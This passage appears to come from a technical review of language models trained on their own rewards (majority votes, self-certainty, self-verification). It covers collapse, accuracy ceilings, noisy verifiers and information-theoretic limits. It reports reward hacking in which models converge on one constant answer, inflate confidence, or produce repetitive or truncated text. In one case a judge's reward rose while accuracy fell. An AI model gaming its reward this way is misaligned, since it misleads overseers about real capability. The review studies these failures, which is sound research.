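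The step counts from the two groups are not directly comparable because Shafayat and colleagues used 16 questions per step, while He and colleagues used 64 by default. Their models and learning algorithms also differed. Both groups still found that accuracy rose and then fell. Because the collapse persisted across settings, He and colleagues interpret it as a sign of a fundamental limit.

Accuracy can also rise and then fall when the reward comes from outside the model, so a fall alone does not show that the model's own signal is to blame. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on programming problems with a reward from an external code grader. In one long run, the share of problems solved on the first try rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200. Accuracy also rose and then fell in shorter runs with several random seeds. Shafayat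 and colleagues' oracle runs help identify the cause of the fall in their experiment, because the same algorithm kept improving on the same questions when it had true answers.

### Why sharpening can end in collapse

The theorem about votes doesn't predict this kind of collapse. If training sharpened the model's answers to each question separately, the model would end up always giving the answer that won the vote, and its accuracy would approach the share of questions on which that answer is right. That share is normally higher than the starting accuracy, because votes tend to be more accurate than single responses. For accuracy to fall near zero, the model has to stop giving right answers that already had a majority.

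Shafayat and colleagues offer a simple reason why accuracy might fall. If a model gives the same answer to every question, its answers always agree, so it gets the highest possible reward. Because all questions share the model's parameters, training can push the model toward this shortcut, especially when learning to solve the problems is harder. The model then gives that one answer even to questions where its majority answer used to be correct.

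Accuracy on a single question can also rise and then fall if the reward is certainty instead of agreement. Lu and colleagues prove this with a made-up model that has three kinds of response. The most common kind is wrong and has the lowest certainty. The correct kind is less common but more certain, and a very rare wrong kind is the most certain. Training on self-certainty increases a parameter θ without limit, and the probabilities change as follows.

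| θ | Common, wrong | Right | Rare at first, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| 1 | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| 2 | 29% | 51% | 20% |
| 3 | 9% | 44% | 47% |
| 4 | 2% | 25% | 73% |

At first, probability moves mostly from the common wrong response to the right one. Later it moves from the right response to the most certain one, and accuracy eventually falls to zero. The model's average certainty keeps rising throughout the decline. The same reward produces both the early gain and the later loss, so the loss can't be predicted from the gain. Lu and colleagues present this as a simplified illustration, and it shows only that accuracy can rise and then fall in this way.

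Their experiments with Intuitor, which rewards average self-certainty, showed a similar divergence. Between training steps 30 and 80, Qwen3-1.7B's average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5, while its accuracy on held-out MATH problems fell from 73.4% to zero. One problem was to add up the divisors of 284, excluding 284 itself. A late version of the model worked out that 2 × 142 = 284 and checked its list repeatedly, but still omitted 142. Its self-certainty on that response was 101.6, compared with 93.7 for an earlier version's correct response.

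### Different rewards, different failures

How training fails depends on what else the reward favors. He and colleagues compared five rewards on the same model and questions, tuning the settings separately for each.

| Reward | What happened | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Slow decline, no collapse within one pass | Rewards answers, so wording matters less |
| Self-certainty | Slow decline, no collapse within one pass | Pushes less directly toward probable responses |
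| Sequence probability | Responses became too short | Every extra token lowers the product |
| Mean log-probability | Responses became repetitive | Repeated tokens are easy to predict and raise the average |
| Negative token entropy | Responses became repetitive | Repeated tokens also lower the average uncertainty |

Averaging the log-probabilities avoids the bias toward short responses, but here it led to repetition instead. Repairing one unintended incentive can expose another.

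Results for self-certainty also conflict. Lu and colleagues saw accuracy fall to zero by step 80, whereas He and colleagues found self-certainty to be one of the two most stable rewards, although its gains were limited. Lu and colleagues used a learning rate three times as high, a different version of the model and different questions. Any of these could explain the conflict, so neither result shows how quickly self-certainty fails in general.

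### Training on a few problems

He and colleagues trained the model on 25 MATH-500 problems, one at a time, to see sharpening without interference from other questions. They used mean log-probability as the reward and tracked the model's greedy-decoding answer over 100 passes on each problem. On 22 problems, the answer stayed right or stayed wrong while the model grew more confident in it. Two answers changed from wrong to right, and one changed from right to wrong.

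Whether the highest-reward response was correct explains most of the changes in which problems the model solved. On the two problems the model learned to solve, that response was usually right even while the greedy answer was wrong, so the model had knowledge that its greedy answer didn't show. On the problem the model stopped solving, the highest-reward response alternated between right and wrong. Training on a problem whose highest-reward response is wrong could still help the model solve other problems.

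He and colleagues next varied the size of the question set from 32 to 16,384, using majority votes and 600 steps of 32 questions each. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 questions but collapsed with 512 or more. When they repeated the smaller sizes with three random seeds, the runs with 32 questions never collapsed and those with 512 always did. Repetition alone therefore does not cause collapse, since the model saw each question 600 times in the set of 32 and only about once in the set of 16,384.

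They argue that a small set leads the model to memorize a few isolated answers without changing its general behavior. As evidence, they report that the model trained on 512 questions drifted about twice as far from its starting version as the one trained on 32, which is a modest difference for such different outcomes. Shafayat and colleagues' explanation follows more directly from how training works. On a small set, the votes soon become unanimous, so every advantage is zero and the model stops changing. A large set keeps supplying questions on which the responses disagree, so training keeps pushing the model to become more consistent.

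This would also explain why accuracy tends not to collapse when a model trains on the test questions themselves. He et al. trained on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, an American competition, and accuracy rose and then leveled off on both those problems and AIME 2024. Shafayat et al. trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and also saw no collapse, even though the model ended up giving a single answer to nearly every question. These gains are real, but they are weak evidence about the effects of training on a large and varied set.

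### Collapse as a test of the starting model

Models differ greatly in how long they can train before their accuracy collapses. On DAPO, reward accuracy fell to nearly zero by step 40 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that DeepSeek had trained on its larger model's outputs stayed above 80% throughout. Larger models were not more stable, and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model collapsed sooner than the 1.7-billion-parameter one.

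He et al. propose using this difference to choose models for ordinary training with true answers. They measure it by the *model collapse step*, the step at which reward accuracy drops below 1% during majority-vote training. Across seven models from three families, those that collapsed later gained more on AIME 2024 from training with true answers. The collapse step predicted these gains better than the gap between pass@256 and pass@1 did. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, measuring the step for all seven models took 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training them with true answers.

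The idea is sensible, since a model whose votes are often right has a good basis for further learning, but the evidence is thin. In the accelerated runs, three models collapsed between steps 14 and 22 and the other four between steps 112 and 195, so a strong correlation could come mostly from the difference between these two groups. He and colleagues also say the test needs no true answers, but reward accuracy, as they define it, compares votes with an answer key. A version that works without one would have to detect collapse in some other way.

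### Can a better signal prevent collapse?

Some remedies change the labels or the questions. Shafayat and colleagues had the starting model vote once on every question, then trained against the stored results as fixed labels. Training became much more stable and performed similarly to SRT, which suggests that updating the labels brings little benefit and adds to the instability. Fixed labels also remove the reward for template answers, because the model can no longer change the label by changing its vote.

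Accuracy can still collapse when the labels are fixed. Like Shafayat and colleagues, He and colleagues fixed the votes at the start, but they reused the original responses for 1,024 updates instead of sampling new ones. Agreement with the votes reached 100%, and accuracy on all three competition tests fell to zero. Shafayat and colleagues' model kept producing new responses, which seems to be an important difference.

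Training on easier questions also helps prevent collapse. Shafayat and colleagues kept only the third of DAPO on which the starting model agreed with itself most often, which they could select without an answer key. A model trained on this third did not collapse over three passes and performed about as well as one trained on the whole set with true answers. This fits the theory, because large majorities are more often right. But this selection leaves out the harder problems, where a substitute for true answers would be most useful.

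Lu and colleagues instead change the signal to their stricter, window-by-window test of certainty. Their method, Selective Internal Feedback (SIF), also ignores responses shorter than 550 tokens and skips questions on which all the remaining responses earn the same reward. When Qwen3-1.7B was trained on MATH, the share of correct responses in the training batches fell from 68.6% midway through training to 24.6% at the end with Intuitor, but only from 75.2% to 71.1% with SIF.

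To test whether part of SIF's stability came simply from training on fewer responses, Lu and colleagues ran Intuitor while discarding responses at random. Discarding 10% left a final accuracy of zero, and discarding 40% left 15.1%, down from a peak of 72.7%. In a separate comparison, they randomly discarded the same share of responses as SIF did at each step, and accuracy ended at 61.8%, compared with 72.7% for SIF. Which responses are discarded therefore matters, and SIF is a clear improvement over average self-certainty under these conditions.

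These experiments don't establish whether SIF prevents collapse or only delays it. The MATH runs lasted 115 steps, a single pass through about 7,400 questions, and the runs on test questions lasted 80. The largest model had 3 billion parameters. The learning rate also decreased during each run, so the model changed less toward the end, which makes any late decline look smaller. Even so, accuracy in the training batches fell by four points. On JEEBench, a set of Indian engineering entrance problems, one model trained on the test questions peaked at 17.3% at step 30 and fell to 15.5% by step 80. Lu and colleagues offer no guarantee that SIF stays stable.

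A run of 115 steps is too short to distinguish the two possibilities. In He and colleagues' experiments, ordinary majority voting with eight responses per question and the same 64 questions per step would also have looked stable at step 115, since it remained stable through a full pass through DAPO, about 270 steps, and lasted until around step 1,000 with the best settings.

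## Where the ceiling lies: votes, samples and checking

A model's accuracy may stop improving even if it never collapses during training. Researchers call the level where it stops a ceiling. Some place it at the accuracy of the model's majority vote before training (maj@k). Others place it at the model's *coverage* (pass@k for large k) or its accuracy at checking answers. These levels can be far apart, so a model can pass one and stay well below another.

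Suppose a model faces two problems. On problem A, it gives the right answer 40% of the time and each wrong answer less often. On problem B, it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time.

| Measure | Problem A | Problem B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer (pass@1) | 40% | 30% | 35% |
| Vote over many samples | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| At least one right in 10 (pass@10) | 99% | 97% | 98% |
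| Vote among the answers a checker accepts | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last row assumes a checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. On problem B, accepted right answers then make up 27% of all samples and accepted copies of the popular wrong answer make up 15%, so the right answer wins the vote. If the checker accepted that wrong answer 60% of the time, the accepted copies would make up 30% of all samples, the wrong answer would win again, and the average would drop back to 50%. The checking ceiling therefore depends on how often the checker accepts the mistakes the model tends to make.

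*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) points out that when the model also writes its own training problems, its limited ability to invent new ones can become another ceiling.

### The vote before training

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SeRL*, argue that training on majority votes cannot raise pass@1 on the training questions above the maj@k measured before training. At best, such training teaches the model to give the majority answer every time. In the example, pass@1 would rise from 40% to 100% on problem A and fall from 30% to 0% on problem B, for an average of 50%. If the model generalizes well, they expect the same limit to apply to similar test questions.

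The argument holds exactly only if the majority answers never change. But most methods take a new vote at every step, and Hwang and colleagues showed that a right answer in second place can win by chance. Training on one question also changes the model's answers to others. If training on problem A raised the right answer's share on problem B from 30% to 45% and lowered the most common wrong answer's share to 35%, the next vote on problem B would give the right label.

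He and colleagues tested an extreme case of this influence between questions. They trained a model on 32 competition problems where the majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After the first 100 training steps, the vote never matched the true answer to any of them. Accuracy on two other sets of competition problems still rose, so the vote's accuracy on the training questions did not limit accuracy elsewhere. Their explanation is that sharpening carries over to other problems and helps wherever the model's most likely answer is right. Test accuracy could rise in this way and still stay below the accuracy of the initial majority vote on the same tests.

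Zuo and colleagues' results with TTRL challenge the ceiling more directly. They reported that the trained models consistently scored above the starting model's majority vote. This contradicts the ceiling as Fang and colleagues state it, because the models were trained on the test questions themselves. On some datasets, single responses from Huang and colleagues' PaLM had also beaten its majority vote from before training.

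Some of the excess may have little to do with reasoning. A base model loses votes when its responses have no readable answer, and training can fix this. Small test sets also make the comparison noisy, since each of the 30 problems on AIME 2024 is worth 3.3 points. Even so, the starting model's majority-vote accuracy looks more like a rough guide to where gains slow down than a hard limit on training.

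### Can the ceiling keep rising?

If a round of training makes the model's votes more accurate, the next round starts with better labels and has a higher limit. Fang and colleagues write that if maj@k kept improving, the model could potentially improve without bound.

The vote can improve every round and still have a ceiling. If the first round added 4 points and each later round added half as much as the one before, the total gain would never reach 8 points.

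The gains ran out in Fang and colleagues' experiments. They started with 500 questions from MATH, had each model write more questions, and used votes among 16 responses as the reward. One round covered 7,500 questions. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 with greedy decoding.

| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 47.6% | 48.6% | 50.4% | 52.6% | 52.7% | 52.1% | 52.0% |
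| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.2% | 74.2% | 74.8% | 75.8% | 75.4% | 76.0% | 76.1% |

Neither model's majority vote over 16 samples kept improving over the rounds. Fang and colleagues conclude that the ceiling did not rise, while single answers improved until they matched it. They call unlimited improvement through self-play "currently an unrealistic expectation".

In Wilson and colleagues' short runs, training on votes raised the accuracy of the majority vote over 64 samples (maj@64) by 2.6 points. The moving-ceiling argument therefore describes a real effect, but the effect is small in these experiments, and nobody has shown that it continues for many rounds.

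Training with votes can also match training with true answers at first, even if its ceiling is lower. Fang and colleagues trained both models for one round on the full MATH training set, once with votes and once with true answers. On MATH-500, Llama scored 49.8% with votes and 49.7% with true answers, and Qwen scored 75.4% and 74.8%. But Llama reached 52.6% with votes in the multi-round experiment, so the one-round comparison ended before vote training had reached its limit. It therefore cannot show whether training with true answers would eventually have gone further.

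### The generation-verification gap

A model that recognizes right answers better than it produces them can learn from its own judgments. In *Mind the Gap*, Song and colleagues (2024) call the potential benefit the *generation-verification gap*, the gain in accuracy from giving more weight to answers the model rates highly, for example by discarding the ones it rejects.

Let p be the share of the model's answers that are right. Let TPR (the true-positive rate) be the share of right answers that the checker accepts, and FPR (the false-positive rate) the share of wrong answers that it accepts. With simple filtering, the accuracy of the accepted answers is

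p · TPR / (p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR)

Subtracting p gives the gap:

gap = p(1 − p)(TPR − FPR) / (p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR)

On problem B, filtering with the checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones raises accuracy from 30% to 56%, a gap of 26 points.

The formula gives a gap of zero in three cases. If p is 0, there are no right answers to keep, and if p is 1, there are no wrong ones to remove. If TPR equals FPR, the verdicts carry no information about which answers are right. This can easily happen with questions of fact. A model that does not know when an obscure composer was born usually has no easier way to check a proposed year.

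Training on accepted answers also tends to close the gap. With the same checker, a model that is right 95% of the time would gain only 3 points from filtering. Filtering also removes the mistakes the checker can spot and leaves the ones it accepts, so its false positive rate rises toward its true positive rate. If the checker accepts a particular wrong answer as often as it accepts right ones, filtering will not reduce that answer's share relative to theirs, however often it is repeated.

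Song and colleagues found that a version of the gap grows steadily with pretraining compute. A larger model may therefore gain more from judging its own answers, but it still gains nothing on questions where it can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

### What the Countdown experiment measured

The arithmetic puzzle Countdown should have a wide generation-verification gap. Finding a way to make 45 from 3, 7 and 8 takes a search, but checking that (7 + 8) × 3 works is easy. He and colleagues reported steady gains from training a model on its own verdicts, using 4,000 such puzzles for training and 1,000 for testing. These gains are important evidence that a closed loop can avoid collapse, so it matters what actually computed the reward.

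Their description is ambiguous, but the model's verdicts very probably served as the reward, and the ground-truth scoring function, a program that evaluates the expression, was used for measurement and for the oracle runs. They write that they used this function "for reward score computation", which, taken literally, would make the experiment another case of oracle training. However, they list oracle training as a separate condition and describe the model's verdict as the proxy reward used during training. The reward also agreed with the truth only part of the time, whereas a reward from the program would always have agreed.

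That agreement, which settled above one half, is weak evidence of good checking. If 60% of the expressions were right and the model accepted all of them, its verdicts would agree with the truth 60% of the time, but TPR and FPR would both be 1 and the gap between them would be zero. The share of right expressions kept rising during training, which is better evidence because useless verdicts would not explain the rise.

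The model also had help with checking. The more successful prompt from He and colleagues listed the steps: reject anything that isn't a valid expression, confirm that each number appears exactly once, and compare the result with the target. It also told the model not to look for its own solution. The base model failed to learn with a shorter list of four checks. People had already worked out a checking procedure, which many problems lack, so the model only had to follow instructions and do simple arithmetic.

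### How wrong a checker can be

The difference between TPR and FPR also determines whether reinforcement learning with an imperfect checker moves a model toward correct answers. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) calls this difference J, after Youden's index in statistics. J is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one no better than chance, and negative for one that is more likely to accept a wrong answer than a right one. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes that the same factor appears in other analyses of imperfect rewards.

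Rad and colleagues derive how the share of wrong responses to a question, b, changes under GRPO. In the simplest case, with small steps, the equation is

rate of change of b = −η · (J / σ) · b²(1 − b)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. Above zero, wrong responses die out. Below zero, they take over. The size of J affects only the speed, and by their estimate training with J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect checker.

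They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly changing some of the verdicts. The table shows the share of held-out problems the model solved on the first try after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs.

| Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | J | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | | 12.8% |
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
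| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction changed where the theory predicts, but the runs were too short to test the stronger claim that noisy and perfect checkers eventually lead to the same accuracy. The two rows with J = 0.3 suggest that accepting wrong answers does more harm than rejecting right ones, at least early in training.

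Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, used a different kind of error. They reversed the verdicts on every response in a random share q of the question groups. This reverses the advantages in those groups, so the average learning signal is multiplied by 1 − 2q. They trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short Python problems. With no errors, its score on the unit tests late in training averaged 89.0%. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average stayed within one point of that, and with 30% it was about two points lower. It dropped substantially at 40% and above, even though J was still positive at 40%.

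Those figures come from only 90 test problems, and a loss of almost three points at 20% errors is within the uncertainty. The type of error also mattered. With 10% errors, reversing verdicts separately for each response or each test gave lower scores than reversing them for a whole group. Plesner and colleagues say their results do not establish a general threshold for checker accuracy.

### Errors that repeat

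Both groups added new random errors each time the model encountered a question. A model judging its own answers instead tends to accept the same wrong answer repeatedly. For example, majority voting on problem A rewards every right response and no wrong one, so J is 1. On problem B, it rewards none of the right responses and 50 out of every 70 wrong ones, so J is −0.71. Pooling equal numbers of responses to the two problems gives a seemingly safe J of +0.19, but training would still push the model toward the wrong answer on problem B.

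*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) warns that averages can hide a problem with real test suites, which repeatedly accept the same kinds of faulty program. The weak suites in that study still separated right programs from wrong ones on average, and training did not amplify wrong answers in any of three model families. But some tasks let through far more wrong programs than others, and they were largely the same tasks for all three families. If different models tend to make the same mistakes, using a second model as the checker may remove fewer of the repeated errors than hoped.

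Plesner and colleagues also tried having a language model predict whether each test would pass, instead of running the tests. The model in training started at 48.7% and peaked at 90.0% with real test results, 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, the score peaked after only 39 steps and ended at 65.2%, while the judge's reward kept rising.

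Both judges accepted more than 90% of the right answers, but a smaller share of the answers accepted by the 4-billion-parameter judge were right. These are single runs, and the judges were separate from the model being trained, so neither run was a closed loop. They are still closer to self-judgement than the experiments with random errors. A judge half the size of the solver produced a large gain at first, but reward and accuracy then diverged, as they do when models train on their own votes.

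### Do even true answers add ability?

Better checking can take a model past the accuracy of its own vote, but coverage might still be a limit. In Rad and colleagues' equation, a question the model never answers correctly has b = 1, so its rate of change is zero even with a perfect checker. If the equation describes real training, then no reward, whether from true answers or from the model itself, can teach the model to solve problems it never solves by sampling.

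Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after training with true rewards. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models did better when both were given many attempts. This held across several algorithms, model families and kinds of task. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly raises the probability of solutions the model could already produce.

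Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, reached the opposite conclusion. They trained a model for longer and on a wider mix of tasks, with a penalty for drifting from a reference model that they periodically reset. The trained model had higher pass@k than the base model on many tasks, including some that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had. On this view, the earlier results came from stopping training too soon.

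Two papers from 2026 disagree about whether lost coverage results from a flaw in how researchers usually train models or is unavoidable when raising pass@1.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) treats this shrinkage largely as a flaw and traces it to problems the model rarely solves, between about 0.2% and 10% of the time. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight responses contains no right answer 92% of the time. Every reward is then zero, and the problem has no direct effect on training. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems change the parameters that all problems share, so the rare right answer may disappear before training can reinforce it.

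To test this explanation, Zhou sampled eight responses per problem from the starting model. The model received ordinary training on problems where at least one response was right. On the rest, the only training signal was a penalty for drifting from the starting model. This gave higher pass@1 and coverage than ordinary training on Omni-MATH, a set of competition problems, in experiments with three random seeds. So at least some of the loss is avoidable. However, the method doesn't help the model find solutions it never had, and it needs an answer key to decide which problems get only the penalty.

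Training on votes would probably make the model worse at these problems. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 5% and the most common wrong one 30%. With true rewards, two-thirds of the groups give no training signal and the rest push the model toward the right answer. A vote usually rewards a wrong answer, so most groups would push the model in the wrong direction.

### A price for every gain

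Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, argues that some loss is unavoidable. The paper treats a model as a mixture of solution strategies that it uses across many problems. If wⱼ is the probability of using strategy j and qₓⱼ is the chance that this strategy solves problem x, then the chance of solving the problem is

pₓ = Σⱼ wⱼ · qₓⱼ

In this account, training multiplies each strategy's weight by a factor that grows with that strategy's average success. The weights must add up to 1, so raising one lowers another. If each strategy is the only way to solve certain problems, any gain in pass@1 must make at least one problem harder for the model.

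For example, suppose one strategy always solves seven out of ten problems and a second always solves the other three. A model that uses each strategy half the time has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@10 of 99.9%. If training makes the model use the first strategy 90% of the time, pass@1 rises to 66% and pass@10 falls to 90%.

The conclusion depends on strategies being specialized. Liu gives a counterexample in which a third strategy is nearly as good as two specialized strategies on their own problems and much better on another problem. Moving weight from those two to the third in the right proportions makes two problems easier and none harder. Even when some problem does become harder, the base model is certain to overtake the trained one at large k only if the hardest problems depend on strategies with below-average success.

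The set-up also excludes two ways a real model might improve. First, the weights are the same for every problem, so the model cannot learn to recognize which strategy a problem needs. In the example, a model that learned this would solve all ten problems on the first try. Liu proves that if each problem had its own independent weights, training at full precision would not make any problem harder. Second, the strategies and their success rates are fixed, so the model cannot invent a strategy or get better at carrying one out.

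Liu writes that reinforcement "cannot widen the reasoning frontier". This is partly an assumption of the framework, and the ProRL results are evidence against assuming it in general. Zhou's experiment does not contradict the theorem, because Liu allows a change of method to improve both pass@1 and coverage when ordinary training had not reached the best available trade-off between them.

### What pass@k can and cannot prove

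A model that fails a problem in k samples may still be able to solve it. After 256 failures in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. A problem that it solves once in a thousand attempts would go unsolved in 256 samples 77% of the time. In unrestricted sampling every token has a nonzero probability, so a model can in principle produce any short solution given enough attempts, and coverage therefore always depends on the number of attempts.

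This makes it hard to prove that training created a new ability. If training raised the success rate on a problem from 0.1% to 5%, the base model would probably fail in all 256 samples and the trained model would almost certainly succeed at least once. The result would look the same if the base model's rate had been exactly zero. The difference between a rare ability and none hardly matters for most practical purposes, since a solution that appears once in a thousand attempts is of little use without a way to recognize it.

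A fall in pass@k is also ambiguous, because correct solutions may have become rarer or may have practically disappeared. In the example with two strategies, the trained model still solves each of the three neglected problems 10% of the time. Its pass@10 is clearly lower than before, but its pass@100 is almost 100% again. Comparing the models over a range of k can distinguish these cases, up to the largest k tested.

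A model can also succeed within k samples by guessing. On a question with four options, 16 random guesses include the right answer 99% of the time. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 256 random guesses would still include the right one 23% of the time. A model that can rule out most of those numbers would do much better, even without a valid solution. High coverage on such tests therefore overstates how many problems the model can reason through. Checking the reasoning as well as the final answer would give a more reliable measure.

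## The argument that a closed loop cannot add knowledge

The ceilings described so far come from counting a model's right and wrong answers. A more general argument, from information theory, would apply to every closed loop, whatever signal served as the reward.

1. A closed loop computes everything it produces from the model's weights, the list of questions and random numbers.
2. Processing cannot increase information about the world.
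3. Doing well in a new domain takes information about the world that the weights lack.
4. A closed loop therefore cannot make a model do well in a new domain.

The first premise is close to a definition of a closed loop, and the second is a theorem. The main difficulties are the third premise and whether "information" means the same thing throughout the argument.

### The data-processing inequality

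The theorem is the data-processing inequality. It concerns mutual information, written I(X; Y), which is the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X on average. If someone computes Z from Y with no other access to X, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Suppose a witness reports the result of a coin toss and is right 90% of the time. The report carries 0.53 bits of information about the toss. If a second person retells the report and also gets it wrong 10% of the time, the retelling is right 82% of the time and carries only 0.32 bits. Reworking the report cannot produce more than 0.53 bits about the toss. If another witness also saw the toss, is equally reliable and errs independently, the two witnesses' reports together carry 0.74 bits.

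Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a short proof. Let D be the training data and Z the trained model. There are two ways to add up what D and Z together reveal about X:

I(X; D) + I(X; Z | D) = I(X; Z) + I(X; D | Z)

Here I(X; Z | D) is what Z adds for someone who already has D. If Z comes from D alone, that term is zero. The last term cannot be negative, so I(X; Z) then cannot exceed I(X; D). If an outside signal S also enters training, the limit rises to I(X; D) + I(X; S | D). In the coin example, the extra term is the 0.21 bits from the second witness.

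Random numbers do not raise the limit. Li and colleagues point out that sampling produces varied candidates but does not indicate which are right. A program that prints random seven-digit numbers will eventually print the population of some large city, but nothing in the program will identify that number as the right one.

### Generative Containment

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, apply the inequality to a loop that runs for many rounds. Let Pₜ be the model's weights at round t and X the capability it is meant to acquire. In each round the model generates data Qₜ, and training turns Pₜ and Qₜ into the next weights. They assume that neither step uses any signal about X beyond Pₜ, and that the random numbers are independent of X. This gives the chain

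X → Pₜ → (Pₜ, Qₜ) → Pₜ₊₁

and therefore I(Pₜ₊₁; X) ≤ I(Pₜ; X). They call this result *Generative Containment*. It makes no assumption about how the model generates data or learns from it, so it covers votes, confidence and the model's own verdicts alike.

The chain leaves out questions written by people, which can carry information. For example, "In what year did the bridge collapse?" reveals that the bridge collapsed. If the loop uses a list of such questions, the limit is the combined information in the starting weights and the list.

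A frozen judge is a less obvious case of an outside signal. Li and colleagues count it as one because its standards do not drift as the model trains. But if the judge is a frozen copy of the starting model, it contains only what the starting weights contained, so it can restore what later versions have lost but cannot add new information.

Li and colleagues go further and call collapse "the predicted outcome" of a closed loop. Collapse does not follow from the inequality alone, which allows a loop that loses no information. They add that sampling and optimization errors usually cause some loss in practice, which is plausible, but a model can lose information without losing accuracy. In the earlier example, training on votes raises accuracy from 40% to 93%, although the new weights hold no more information about the answer than the old ones, and probably less, since they no longer show that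 another answer was close. The early gains from training on votes are therefore compatible with Generative Containment.

In Wang and colleagues' basic loop, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base on 500 held-out problems peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and fell to 28.9% by round 15. This decline is not evidence for Generative Containment either, because the argument's assumption did not hold. The loop checked the model's answers against the true ones, so outside information entered in every round.

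### Facts and consequences

The premise about new domains conflates two kinds of ignorance. A model cannot work out a city's population by reasoning if nothing in its weights or questions indicates it. But a model that gets the product of 4,718 and 3,906 wrong does not lack any information about the world, because the rules of arithmetic already determine that the answer is 18,428,508. Proofs are similar, since the axioms determine which theorems follow from them.

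Mutual information measures a reduction in uncertainty, and someone with the axioms and unlimited time to compute has no uncertainty about their consequences. The inequality still holds for a theorem, but only trivially, because both sides are zero. Similarly, if the capability X in Generative Containment is proving theorems from axioms that the weights already contain, the weights carry all the information about X even if the model can hardly prove anything, so the limit is too high to restrict the model's improvement.

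Most subjects mix facts with consequences that can be worked out from them. A pharmacist calculating a child's dose of a medicine needs a fact about the drug and then some arithmetic. Competition mathematics consists mostly of consequences, as does much of programming once a model knows the language, while history depends heavily on facts. The argument therefore needs a narrower category than "a new domain". A closed loop might improve a model's arithmetic on a pharmacy test without teaching it the facts about drugs that it lacks.

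AlphaZero, a 2018 program that learned chess and other board games by playing against itself, shows how much a program can learn by working out the consequences of rules it was given. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) write in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that it used no human games, only the rules and a learning algorithm, both simple to describe. It became superhuman, and its weights came to hold megabytes of information about openings, tactics and the value of pieces. By the usual measures of information, it had learned almost nothing, since anyone with the rules, the algorithm and enough computing power could reproduce the result. Finzi and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that those measures miss something.

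AlphaZero was not a closed loop, because the rules of the game determined who won. But the rules of chess fit on a few pages, so the amount of outside information cannot account for how well it played. The rules already determine which moves are best, and AlphaZero added the computation needed to find good ones.

### Information for an observer with limited computing power

Finzi and colleagues trace the puzzle to an assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. For such an observer, the rules of chess are as good as a complete theory of the game. They propose a measure for observers who can only run programs that finish within a time limit T. Among the programs that predict some data X within that limit, they take the program P that minimizes

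|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to record the data using the program's predictions. For the best program, the first term is the *epiplexity* of the data, the amount of structure the observer can extract. The second is the part that still looks random to that observer.

Computation can increase either part. For example, a pseudorandom generator can stretch a 256-bit key into a string of a million bits. An observer with unlimited time could try every key, so for that observer the string contains at most 256 bits of information. For an observer with limited time, it contains nearly a million bits, because under standard cryptographic assumptions no fast program can distinguish the string from coin tosses. This information is useless, though, because it is noise and has almost no epiplexity.

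Finzi and colleagues also tested cellular automata, in which a fixed rule sets each cell in a row to 0 or 1 based on the previous values of that cell and its two neighbors. They ran three rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the final row from the first.

| Rule | Behavior | Prediction error during training | Apparent randomness | Structure learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
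| 15 | Periodic | Fell quickly, then leveled off | Low | Low |
| 30 | Chaotic | Did not fall | High | Low |
| 54 | Complex, partly predictable | Kept falling slowly | Medium | High |

In all three cases, the first row and the rule determine the final row, so the final row adds no information in the classical sense. But the cases are very different to a limited observer. Almost the same program, run for the same number of steps, produced one result that was trivial, one that looked like noise, and one that a model could keep learning from.

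So computation can create information that a model can use, but it doesn't always. Given a standard cryptographic assumption, Finzi and colleagues prove that epiplexity can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. They acknowledge that this rate is modest and far slower than the growth they see in some natural data. They also stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that what a model learns will help on any particular unfamiliar task.

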